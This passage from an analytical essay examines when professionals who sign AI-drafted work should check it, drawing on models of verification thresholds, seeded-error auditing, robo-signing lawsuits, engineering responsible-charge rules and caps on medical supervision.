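Not checking can also be the right decision for everyone. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who counts all the harm an error causes, including harm to other people. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above a threshold, which is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, divided by the difference between the time lost later if it is missed and the time needed to repair it now. In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses someone 600 minutes. The threshold is 5 / 590, so checking takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

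The threshold depends on whose losses the worker counts. If the signer herself loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, her own threshold is 5 / 50, or 10%. When between 0.85% and 10% of drafts are wrong, she gains by signing them unread, but the people who rely on her lose more than she saves. If a missed error could make a floor collapse, the harm is so great that the proper threshold is close to zero, and her interests conflict with everyone else's over a wider range of error rates.

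A signer needs to know the error rate before she can safely stop checking drafts. Lijo calculates that 352 consecutive drafts would have to pass a full check without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.85%. A vendor's accuracy figure from another kind of work would not substitute for those checks.

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about the drafter's error rate, using an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer could check the nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. When he told it the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

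The AI reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, predict similarly sudden changes in people. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and verify the result, or use the AI's result without verifying it. The benefit of verifying is proportional to the AI's error rate. A very small difference in how well she spots errors can move her from one option to another, even if she is fully rational and judges the AI accurately. An employer who expects checking to decline gradually may therefore get little warning before it stops.

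Some experimental evidence suggests that people check an AI's work less carefully when it is usually right. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and critical.

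But people don't always defer to a good system. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports on a study in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI diagnostic tool as without it, though the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same information, so its agreement was not independent confirmation. However, these radiologists were forming their own view of a scan, while a signer usually starts from a finished draft and can more easily leave it as it is.

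### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who tries hard tends to miss a larger share of what she is looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this for visual search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), and psychologists call it the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people more readily answer that nothing is there, so they miss a larger share of targets and raise fewer false alarms. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

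*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more, because each student was wrong about these cells more often than right. A second or third reviewer with the same bias may therefore add less than an employer would hope.

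In the model that Yin and colleagues use, the detection rate depends only on effort. If the prevalence effect carries over to professional review, the same effort also catches a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Naito argues on these grounds that verifying highly accurate output can take more effort rather than less. The prevalence effect probably matters more for some checks than for others. An engineer who skims a page for anything odd is doing something like visual search. One who recomputes the beam from the current drawing will get a different number if the draft used the wrong span, however rare such mistakes are.

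### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that they call sentinel auditing. The employer plants known mistakes, or seeded errors, in a small random share ρ of the drafts and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one she corrects. She knows the seeding rate but can't tell which drafts are seeded. By their Theorem 4.1, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

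ρ × b × (gain in detection from a little more effort) = cost of that effort

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this equation because a seeded draft is always wrong. However good the AI becomes, the reviewer will encounter errors at a rate of at least ρ and will earn money by finding the planted ones.

In the earlier illustration, the condition becomes ρ × b = 200 × e. If the employer seeds 5% of the drafts and pays the reviewer $3,200 for each seeded error she corrects, she will choose an effort of 0.8 and correct 80% of the seeds. The bonuses then cost an average of $128 per draft, plus the cost of making the seeds. This total is the same whether the AI gets 10% or 0.1% of its drafts wrong, whereas the fee for correct items rose from $1,600 to $160,000 as the error rate fell from 10% to 0.1%.

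Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make seeds. The employer can alter a sound AI draft, for example by changing a figure. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the mistakes may not resemble the ones the AI really makes. The employer can also reuse past drafts in which the AI made an error that someone later corrected. These mistakes look natural because the AI really made them, but the supply is limited.

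In simulations, this method cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise statistical estimates. The simulated reviewers responded to incentives as the theory assumes, so the savings don't show that real people would.

Seeding can also measure the detection rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. At that rate, their approval multiplies the odds that a message is sound by at most about 1.5, even if they never reject a sound message.

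The best-known practical use of planted items is in airport security, where screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was not real. A field experiment by Epping and colleagues comes closer to testing how planted items change behaviour. They ran contests on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants received feedback and prizes only for the third of the images that had known answers. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these known-answer images in some contests and 50% in others, while the rate among the remaining images was always 20%.

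When 20% of the planted images showed cancerous cells, participants who gave yes-or-no answers or unadjusted probabilities missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The planted images therefore changed how people judged the other images, which is encouraging for seeding as a remedy for the prevalence effect. But every contest included planted images, in the same proportion and with the same prizes, so the experiment doesn't show that seeding makes people work harder, which is what Theorem 4.1 is about.

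Professional work is also harder to seed than bags or blood cells. An engineer knows her projects and may recognise a calculation from an old job, or notice that a seeded one has no client. Yin and colleagues show that her effort on an ordinary draft depends on how likely she thinks it is to be seeded. Their method still beat the alternatives when they cut that perceived likelihood by a fifth, so some suspicion about which drafts are real does limited damage. But if she can identify every seed before starting work, she has no reason to make an effort on the other drafts.

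A seeded error may also escape into use. The airport software can remove its picture of a gun, but a false beam size in a drawing could reach a builder if someone sends out the wrong version, as happened with the brief in the Florida case. A firm could reduce this danger by revealing the seeded errors after the engineer has made her decision but before she seals anything. It would also need a reliable list of them, which Business Guides evidently lacked for its own directories.

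Seeding also requires an agreed right answer. A beam with the wrong span is a clear mistake, but two good engineers may disagree about how much a clay soil will settle. Yin and colleagues recognise a similar problem with numerical answers. If the planted error is too small, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept it, and if it is too large, she will notice it without really checking. Much of what professionals sign is a matter of judgement, so planted errors would tend to test the parts that are easiest to grade and might draw attention away from the rest.

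Finally, someone has to want the errors found. In the model, the employer pays for the seeded errors and the bonuses because it benefits from accurate work. A firm that earns a fee on each of 80,000 seals may prefer not to know what share of errors its engineer catches, especially if that figure could come out in a lawsuit. The families who will live in the houses would like to know, but they have no access to the drafts.

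## What happened when signatures were mass-produced before AI

In July 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that polices consumer lending and debt collection, sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, and its three principal partners. The firm collected credit-card debts for banks and for debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts at a steep discount. The complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014), alleged that the firm had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in Georgia from 2009 through 2013. The firm employed hundreds of support staff but only 8 to 16 lawyers at any one time.

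According to the complaint, support staff decided whom to sue, worked out the principal, interest and fees, and drafted the papers. The lawyers relied on an automated system and the staff's research to determine whether a debt was too old to sue on or the consumer had gone bankrupt. Staff put the finished suits into mail buckets for the lawyers, who checked grammar and spelling. The firm allegedly expected them to spend no more than a minute on each suit.

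One lawyer at Frederick J. Hanna & Associates signed about 85% of the suits the firm filed in 2009 and 2010, or about 138,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said "over 130,000" when it announced its case against the firm. A full-time lawyer works about 4,000 hours in two years, which leaves about 1.8 minutes for each of 130,000 suits if the lawyer does nothing else. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia calculated that the lawyer would have had less than a minute per suit. But the court assumed 40-hour weeks and about 1,300 suits a week, which also gives about 1.8 minutes. The court's lower figure therefore depends on the CFPB's allegation about what the firm expected, since the number of suits alone doesn't support it.

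The firm as a whole had more time than that for the roughly 70,000 suits it filed each year. If 8 lawyers had shared the suits and done no other work, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each, and 16 lawyers could have spent about 27. They did have other work, but a shortage of reviewer time can't fully explain a one-minute review, because the firm gave 85% of the signing to one person.

Incentives may explain more of it. Most consumers either never responded, so the firm won by default, or agreed to settle, so a suit with a mistake would usually have brought in money just as a sound one did. When consumers did respond, the firm's lawyers routinely dropped the case. They dismissed more than 40,000 suits after serving them, about 11% of the total. The CFPB said it believed the firm often dropped cases because it could not substantiate its claims. But the complaint gave no reason for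 the dismissals, and a firm might also drop a valid claim that costs more to argue than it is worth. Consumers who hired lawyers were almost four times as likely to have their cases dismissed, though people with good defences may also be more likely to hire a lawyer. The 40,000 dismissals are therefore not a count of errors, and nobody knows how many of the uncontested suits were wrong.

The firm denied the allegations and said in a statement that it had faithfully followed Georgia's rules of procedure and federal precedent (American Banker, *Firm Accused of Operating Collection Lawsuit "Mill"*).

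### What a lawyer's signature implies

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to imply falsely that a communication is "from an attorney". In Clomon v. Jackson (1993), a federal appeals court applied this to a lawyer who had let a collection agency send out letters with a copy of his signature, without reviewing the letters or the debtors' files. Although he was a lawyer and had authorised the letters, the court held that his signature implied that he had directly controlled or supervised the process and had formed an opinion about how to handle the recipient's case. Other courts adopted this rule, known as the meaningful involvement doctrine, and ask what the "least sophisticated consumer" would take the signature to mean. In Avila v. Rubin (1996), another appeals court explained that the signature matters to debt collectors because a debtor who hears from an attorney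 knows the stakes have risen.

The Hanna firm asked the court to dismiss the CFPB's case, arguing that the doctrine was about letters, which threaten a lawsuit that may never come, while a filed complaint truthfully tells consumers that they have been sued. The court rejected this argument in July 2015, reasoning that a consumer who receives a signed complaint is likely to believe that a lawyer has reviewed the account and found the claim valid, and may pay or give up as a result. The court had to assume at that stage that the CFPB's allegations were true, so it decided only that the case could go ahead.

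In a footnote, the court noted that under Georgia's rules, a lawyer who signs a pleading certifies only that he or she has read it and is not filing it to cause delay. If skimming counts as reading, the Hanna lawyers' certifications were arguably true. Their signatures misled people because people reasonably took them to mean more than Georgia's rules required.

A similar case in New Jersey is better evidence of what high-volume signing looks like, because its facts were largely undisputed. Daniel Bock owed money on a credit card, and the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued him for a debt buyer. Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, described how the firm produced the complaint. Non-lawyers checked that the data were complete, computers twice screened out people who were dead, bankrupt or otherwise unsuitable, and two more teams of non-lawyers checked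 the file again and generated the complaint. A lawyer then saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data, with any warnings, on another. If all seemed well, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature.

Computer records showed that he had Bock's complaint open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected 10. At four seconds each, all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400, and on some days as many as 1,000.

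McNulty saw nothing wrong with using automation and support staff. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the signing lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry that supports a good-faith belief in its claims. Pressler objected that nothing in the complaint against Bock was untrue. McNulty replied that the complaint was false in what it implied about the lawyer's involvement. After an appeal, the court ruled for Bock again, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

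The CFPB lost a related case that did go to trial. The Ohio firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent 4.2 million demand letters between July 2011 and October 2017 under the heading "Attorneys at Law". It signed them in the firm's name, without a lawyer first reviewing each account. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A.*, Judge Donald Nugent (2018) agreed with an advisory jury that the firm's lawyers had been meaningfully involved. They had vetted the clients, written the letter templates and set the criteria computers used to exclude unsuitable accounts. A lawyer also had to review an account before the firm could sue. The jury still found the letters misleading, but Nugent overruled that finding and found no evidence that the letters had harmed anyone.

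Weltman's lawyers may well have prevented more mistakes by designing good exclusion rules than they would have by glancing at millions of accounts. But Judge Nugent found that they had formed no opinion on whether any particular debt was valid before a letter went out. In a survey by the CFPB's expert, 40% of people who saw the letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those who saw a version that called the firm a collection service. Nugent did not find the expert credible, partly because the survey never asked what people meant by "reviewed".

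### What the Hanna settlement required

The 138,000 signatures and one-minute reviews in the Hanna case remain allegations because the case never reached trial. The court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) ended it by agreement, and the firm and its partners neither admitted nor denied the allegations. NARCA (2015), a trade association that the firm belonged to, pointed out that nobody had ruled on the facts and said that many such defendants settle because fighting costs too much.

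The order barred the firm from suing unless it had the original lender's records showing the consumer's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed. The firm also needed either a document the consumer had signed to open the account or a record of the consumer using it. If the client was a debt buyer, the firm needed documents tracing that particular debt through every sale. The lawyer handling the suit had to log into the consumer's file so that the software recorded the visit, review the lender's records and certify in writing that the suit complied with the order. The lawyer also had to confirm the consumer's identity and address, and that the debt was neither too old to sue on nor affected by bankruptcy. The order required these checks to use methods "proven to be historically reliable and accurate", which leaves room for automation.

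The other half of the CFPB's case concerned sworn statements by the firm's clients. The CFPB alleged that the firm used affidavits whose signers claimed personal knowledge of the debts but did not have it. The order banned such affidavits and required the firm to review each year how its clients' signers worked.

These terms did not limit how many suits a lawyer could sign or set a minimum time for each. A login record proves that the lawyer opened a file, not that they read it. Such records may still be useful, since outsiders know about the four seconds in Bock's case only because Pressler's computers logged them. But a lawyer can rush through a certification as quickly as a complaint. Myers (2016), in *Law Firm Assessed $3.1 Million Fine*, noted that the order bound only the Hanna firm, and advised other collection firms to record each review and keep a checklist of what the lawyer had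 looked at.

The firm and its partners also paid a penalty of $3.1 million, which the order forbade them to recover from an insurer. That is less than $9 for each of the 350,000 suits. If a proper review took ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour, reviewing every suit would have cost about $5.8 million, so skipping review would have saved the firm money even after the penalty. At least in money, the stake was capped, as in the earlier model of one licence and many documents. The firm also paid for 17 months of litigation and had to change how it worked.

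No regulator has since said how much review is enough. In 2019 the CFPB proposed a safe harbour, under which lawyers who took certain steps before filing a debt suit would be protected from claims that they had not been meaningfully involved. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020) reports that the agency dropped the idea after industry commenters questioned its authority and feared more litigation, while consumer advocates found the proposal too lenient.

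### Foreclosures and medical claims

Mortgage companies had signed in bulk a few years earlier and on a larger scale. In many American states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a house must file a sworn statement by someone who knows the loan's history. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during his working day. He swore that he had personal knowledge of the loans but did not read most of what he signed. His testimony in a Maine case became national news in 2010, and people began to call the practice robo-signing. Maine's highest court called it reprehensible in Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury (2011).

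In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The sum covered many other abuses, so it doesn't show what the false affidavits alone cost. The terms required signers to have personal knowledge based on their own review of the records, as the Hanna order later did. Unlike the Hanna order, they also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. An independent monitor was set up under the settlement.

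*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a similar practice in health insurance. Cigna's system compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer would pay, and sent mismatches to company doctors, who could reject claims in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that speed. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

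Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system used simple technology to speed up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, however. Those who believed that a doctor had considered their claims were mistaken, because 1.2 seconds is far too short for medical judgement. If the work only requires matching codes, the doctor adds nothing, and the insurer could have told patients that a computer had applied a rule.

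All of this went on for years before outsiders knew about it. Stephan's habits came out when lawyers questioned him under oath, and Cigna's came out through leaked records. A state regulator suspected Hanna's firm early on, but in 2010 Georgia's supreme court stopped the regulator from investigating the firm's daily operations, ruling that how a law firm uses its support staff is part of the practice of law.

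### Judges and patent examiners

These companies may have cut corners because it was profitable, and if so, they tell us little about conscientious professionals. Judges who review search warrants are a useful comparison because they earn nothing extra for approving one quickly. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, examined more than 33,000 reviews in Utah, where police apply for warrants through an electronic system that records when the judge opens and decides each application. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. They approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually.

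These figures are evidence against the idea that only bad actors sign quickly. They don't show that the judges decided wrongly, because the study had no independent measure of which warrants deserved approval. An application to test a suspected drunk driver's blood may be short and routine, and police who expect a judge to read their applications may submit few weak ones. It is also unclear whether judges spent longer on applications that officers brought them on paper.

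The patent study that Naito cites comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used about 1.4 million US applications to follow the same examiners through successive promotions. An examiner at the top grade gets roughly half as many hours per application as one at the bottom. Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion helps separate the effect of having less time from differences in ability or honesty between examiners.

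After a promotion, examiners granted more patents and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a lot of time to prepare. To check whether experience had simply taught examiners to recognise good applications sooner, Frakes and Wasserman separated the effect of promotion from that of years on the job, and looked at how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions. The additional US patents had below-average validity.

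US patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application, far more time than any signer in the debt cases had, and they have no client to please. Even so, a reduction in hours was enough on its own to make their grants less reliable. The debt collectors and insurers had stronger reasons to hurry, and presumably cut their review time much further as a result.

### Whether anything was lost

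The objection that most of this work was clerical is harder to dismiss. Bock owed the money. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, published in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, covered about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage servicers. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers could generally show that they had the right to foreclose. A careful signer would have let most of these foreclosures go ahead.

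But the regulators also found some foreclosures that should have stopped, because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy, had the protection that US law gives serving members of the military, or was keeping up with a trial plan for lower payments. They did not fully analyse the payment histories, so they may have missed others. A reviewer adds value mainly by finding such exceptions, and can't find them by confirming that a form is complete. Several look routine until someone compares the file with another record.

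Computers can do some of these comparisons better than a tired lawyer can. Pressler's software screened for bankruptcies before its lawyer saw a case, and it would make little sense for him to look up 673 people by hand. But no one at the firm, including the lawyer, had seen Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred this debt to the firm's client. Neither document was on the two screens, so spending more time on them would not have helped him.

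## Responsible-charge rules and caps on supervision

The lawyer at Pressler and Pressler saw each case only after other people had made all the important decisions. Under American engineering law, by contrast, an engineer may seal a design only after directing the work that produced it, however good the finished drawings look.

Many state rules follow the Model Law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together 69 US licensing boards. Under the Model Law, boards can discipline licensees for sealing documents that were not prepared by them or by someone under their responsible charge, meaning their direct control and personal supervision. Engineers call this plan stamping. Typically, someone without a licence draws up the plans and pays an engineer to seal them.

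Even an engineer who reads such plans carefully can miss a serious problem. Suppose the client mentioned at the first meeting that a back room would hold shelves of files, and the designer forgot. American codes require designers to allow for about 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre on an office floor and about three times as much under library stacks. The drawings would show a correctly calculated office floor. An engineer who was at the meeting could spot the mistake, but one who saw only the drawings would have no reason to suspect it.

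Under the NCEES Model Rules, an engineer can assume responsible charge of work whose original engineer has left or died, but only by performing all the professional services again, including the calculations and the research into building codes. The successor can reuse the drafting but must be able to prove that they redid the rest, so taking over the work costs nearly as much as starting again. If boards treated an AI system's output the same way, an engineer could keep its drawings but would have to redo any engineering decisions it had made, which would eliminate most of the saving.

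### What the engineer must control

North Carolina changed its responsible-charge rule in May 2024, according to Eben's *Law*, an article for North Carolina Construction News. Engineers could previously have responsible charge only over their own employees' work. They may now have it over a subcontractor's work if they have full professional knowledge of it and control over it. They must have the authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and at the end, and must use that authority throughout. They must personally know the project's scope and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show they understand them. They must also accept full responsibility and keep records proving that they met these requirements, because the burden of proof is on them.

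A board could easily, if only partly, test for responsible charge by picking a sealed drawing at random and asking the engineer why the beam is that size. The engineer with 80,000 calculations would probably fail, since she spent 72 seconds on each. Responsible charge therefore already limits how much an engineer can seal, though it sets no number and boards usually enforce it only after a complaint.

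The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied the rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The guidelines require the licensee to keep direct control, oversee all data inputs and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Licensees should give AI systems only data they have verified, keep records of inputs and outputs, and stay out of fields where they were not already competent.

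The emphasis on inputs is sensible because when an AI system finishes a design in minutes, there is hardly any work in progress to supervise. Most of the engineer's control lies in the instructions and data she provides, which is also where the mistake happened in the filing room example. The reproduction requirement is weaker than it sounds. An engineer who can size a beam by hand can reproduce any one of 80,000 beam calculations, though never all of them. If boards judge that capability one item at a time, she meets the requirement at any volume.

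PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, has gone into more detail. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells members to test an AI tool on problems with known answers and to find out where it fails. They usually can't inspect the training data or inner workings of tools built on large language models, so the regulator expects more human review and independent verification when members use these tools. Members must record which version of a tool they used and how they validated the results, and must tell clients when AI materially influenced the work. They can't use the software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

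But PEGNL does not say how many test problems are enough, and it lets members verify outputs "using traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer who recomputes the beam meets this requirement, and arguably so does one who looks at the result and thinks it seems about right. Disciplinary cases will have to settle whether the regulator meant to allow the second.

NCEES has moved more slowly. It held workshops on AI at its annual meeting (NCEES, 2025) and planned a webinar on the subject for June 2026. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the annual meeting in Nevada that August, and AI is not the stated topic of any of them. The most relevant motion here, in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". NCEES's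 directors endorsed it and proposed that delegates approve it without debate. The motion would only instruct another committee to add this wording to the Model Law, which does not bind engineers until a state enacts it.

The committees were more worried about forgery. They reported that contractors on freelance websites, many of them abroad, were selling plans under stolen names and seals, and that most boards lacked the authority to act against the websites. One committee put off revising the sealing rules until NCEES settles on better security. Better security could stop thieves from using an engineer's seal, but it would not stop an engineer from sealing work she hasn't read.

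### When the preparer has nothing to lose

Senior engineers have never checked everything they seal. They have relied on junior engineers to do the calculations and on colleagues to check them. Those people had jobs and reputations to protect, and often held a licence or hoped to earn one, so they had reason to get the work right and to speak up when they were unsure. On this view, an engineer's seal depended on everyone who contributed having something to lose. An AI system has no licence or career to lose, so the signer must check more of the work or the seal is worth less.

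A senior engineer might have to catch a larger share of the errors in an AI system's work than in a junior engineer's. Suppose a junior engineer makes a serious error in 10% of calculations but catches 70% of those errors before handing the work over. The senior engineer then receives calculations of which 3% are wrong. If she catches half of those errors, 1.5% of all the calculations are still wrong after her review. If an AI system also makes serious errors in 10% of calculations, and nothing catches them before she sees the work, she has to catch 85% of them to reach the same 1.5%.

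However, this depends on the quality of the work that reaches her, not on what the preparer stands to lose. If only 3% of the AI's calculations contain errors, she needs to check no more than before. Engineers have trusted pocket calculators for decades, even though a calculator can't be penalized for errors. But a calculator is narrow and well tested, while a language model can fail in ways that nobody has tested for. A worried junior may also point out, unprompted, that the client's request makes no sense, and a firm can't assume that an AI system will do the same.

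People can be careless even when they have something to lose. In July 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced each long hanger rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on the connections of the upper walkway. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody there had calculated whether the connections could carry the load. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, had relied on his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, who was also licensed. Missouri revoked both men's licences, and a state appeals court upheld the revocations in Duncan v. Missouri Board (1988).

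People with careers to protect may also hide their mistakes. The support staff at the Hanna firm presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but that would have encouraged them to produce more lawsuits rather than better ones. The chain argument is a good reason not to treat an AI draft like a trusted colleague's work, but it does not show that the draft is worse.

### Cases, slides and technicians

Some parts of American medicine set a numerical limit on supervision instead of relying on a general duty to supervise. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays an anaesthesiologist for "medically directing" at most four operations at once. The doctor must examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding stages of the anaesthetic, check on the patient often and stay available for emergencies. Medicare pays half the usual fee for each case, so a doctor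 who directs four earns twice as much as one who handles a single case alone. The cap mainly protects Medicare from paying for supervision that barely took place. A hospital that exceeds it loses money but doesn't necessarily break the law.

Laboratory staff who screen cervical smears for cancer cells face a stricter limit. Congress passed a law in 1988 after the Wall Street Journal reported on laboratories where overworked screeners were missing cancers. Under the rules that followed, a screener may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, across all the laboratories they work for. Those 100 must be spread over at least eight hours, which allows at least 4.8 minutes per slide on average. Supervisors must set a lower limit for anyone whose performance calls for it, and may not use the maximum as a target.

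Many states also limit how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise, so that the pharmacist has enough attention to check what they prepare. But these rules don't limit the number of prescriptions. If a machine lets each technician fill twice as many bottles, the pharmacist has twice as much to check with the same number of technicians. A 2007 study in Medical Care by Daniel Malone and colleagues compared 672 American pharmacies and found that the risk of dispensing drugs that interact dangerously rose by about 3% for each additional prescription a pharmacist handled per hour.

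### Whether the ratio matters

The best evidence on supervision ratios comes from anaesthesia. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Michael Burns and colleagues, 2022) used records of 578,815 major operations at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It calculated the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering at the same time, and compared similar patients having similar surgery. When the anaesthesiologist was covering between one and two operations, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication. The figure was 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four.

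The difference between the lightest and heaviest of these workloads is about 7 patients per 1,000. This was not a randomised trial, so something else about busy days or busy hospitals may explain part of the difference. But hospitals probably give their most difficult patients to doctors with fewer other cases, which would make heavy workloads look safer than they are. Nearly all of these operations were within Medicare's limit of four, so the results suggest that risk rises gradually below the limit and that four is not a safety threshold.

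One reason may be that several patients can need the same doctor at once. Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-Case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, used a hospital's records to work out how often one doctor would be needed in two places at the same time. This would happen on 35% of days if each doctor supervised two operating rooms, and on 99% of days if each supervised three.

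Other studies found little or no harm from thinner supervision. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians* (Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell, 2010) found no increase in deaths or complications in states that had opted out of Medicare's requirement for doctors to supervise nurse anaesthetists. However, the nurse anaesthetists' professional association paid for the study, and many hospitals may have continued supervision when they no longer had to. *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Perioperative Outcomes* (Eric Sun and colleagues, 2019) examined 66,430 operations and found no statistically significant overall difference in patient outcomes when a surgeon's operations overlapped, but high-risk patients did die more often in overlapping operations.

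Together, these studies suggest that having a supervisor oversee more cases at once does little harm to routine cases and more to difficult ones. None of them concerns documents. Unlike a surgical patient, a beam calculation can wait until the engineer is free, so she needs a limit on how many she finishes in a day more than a limit on how many she has open at once.

### What a cap on AI-assisted work would count

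A licensing board that wanted to cap AI-assisted work would have to choose a unit, and each of the obvious ones leaves a way to increase output:

| Unit | Closest existing cap | How output can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents supervised | Technicians per pharmacist | One agent does more work, or starts others |
| Documents signed | Slides per day | Signers combine many items in one document |
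| Pages signed | Page limits on legal briefs | Drafts become denser |
| Hours of review | Limits on working time | Signers spend less time on each item |

The number of agents is the worst unit for a cap, because a single agent could draft all 80,000 calculations. Hours come closest to what is scarce, but a limit on hours alone would not have stopped the engineer, since she seals her 80,000 calculations within an ordinary 1,600-hour year. The limit would also have to set a minimum time per item. The rule on slides sets both a maximum number and a minimum working time. With a minimum of two hours per calculation, she could seal at most 800 a year.

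The slide limit works partly because slides are alike, whereas one engineer's calculation may be for a garden wall and another's for a hospital roof. Even in cytology, regulators had to change how slides were counted when computers began selecting the parts that most needed human review. The US Food and Drug Administration advised laboratories in 2010 to count a slide as half if the screener viewed only the selected parts, as one if she examined all of it by eye, and as one and a half if she did both. Someone who viewed only the selected parts could therefore screen 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The agency's weights are a precedent for counting AI-assisted review, and they show how much the choice of weight matters, since counting a slide as half doubled the permitted volume.

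### Limiting what people may submit

A limit can also apply to the people who submit work. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv can enforce this limit without judging a paper's quality, but it has to know who the submitter is, because anyone who can open extra accounts can avoid the limit. Five co-authors could presumably also take turns and submit ten papers a month between them. Because the limit is on the number of papers, authors also have a reason to put more into each one.

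Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, tries to deal with that last problem. It gives each submission a cost score, which estimates how much work it will make for a reviewer from features that anyone can count. For a patent application these might be the number of claims, the length and the number of references. The institution divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies them together:

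S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is one of those ratios, and each w is a weight the institution would estimate from records of how long reviews took. With every weight set to 1, an application with twice the usual number of claims, three times the usual length and half the usual references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Without the minimum of 1, the short reference list would halve the score, and applicants could offset a very long document by trimming something else. The medians come from a fixed past period, preferably before AI drafting was common, so that the standard does not rise as applications get longer.

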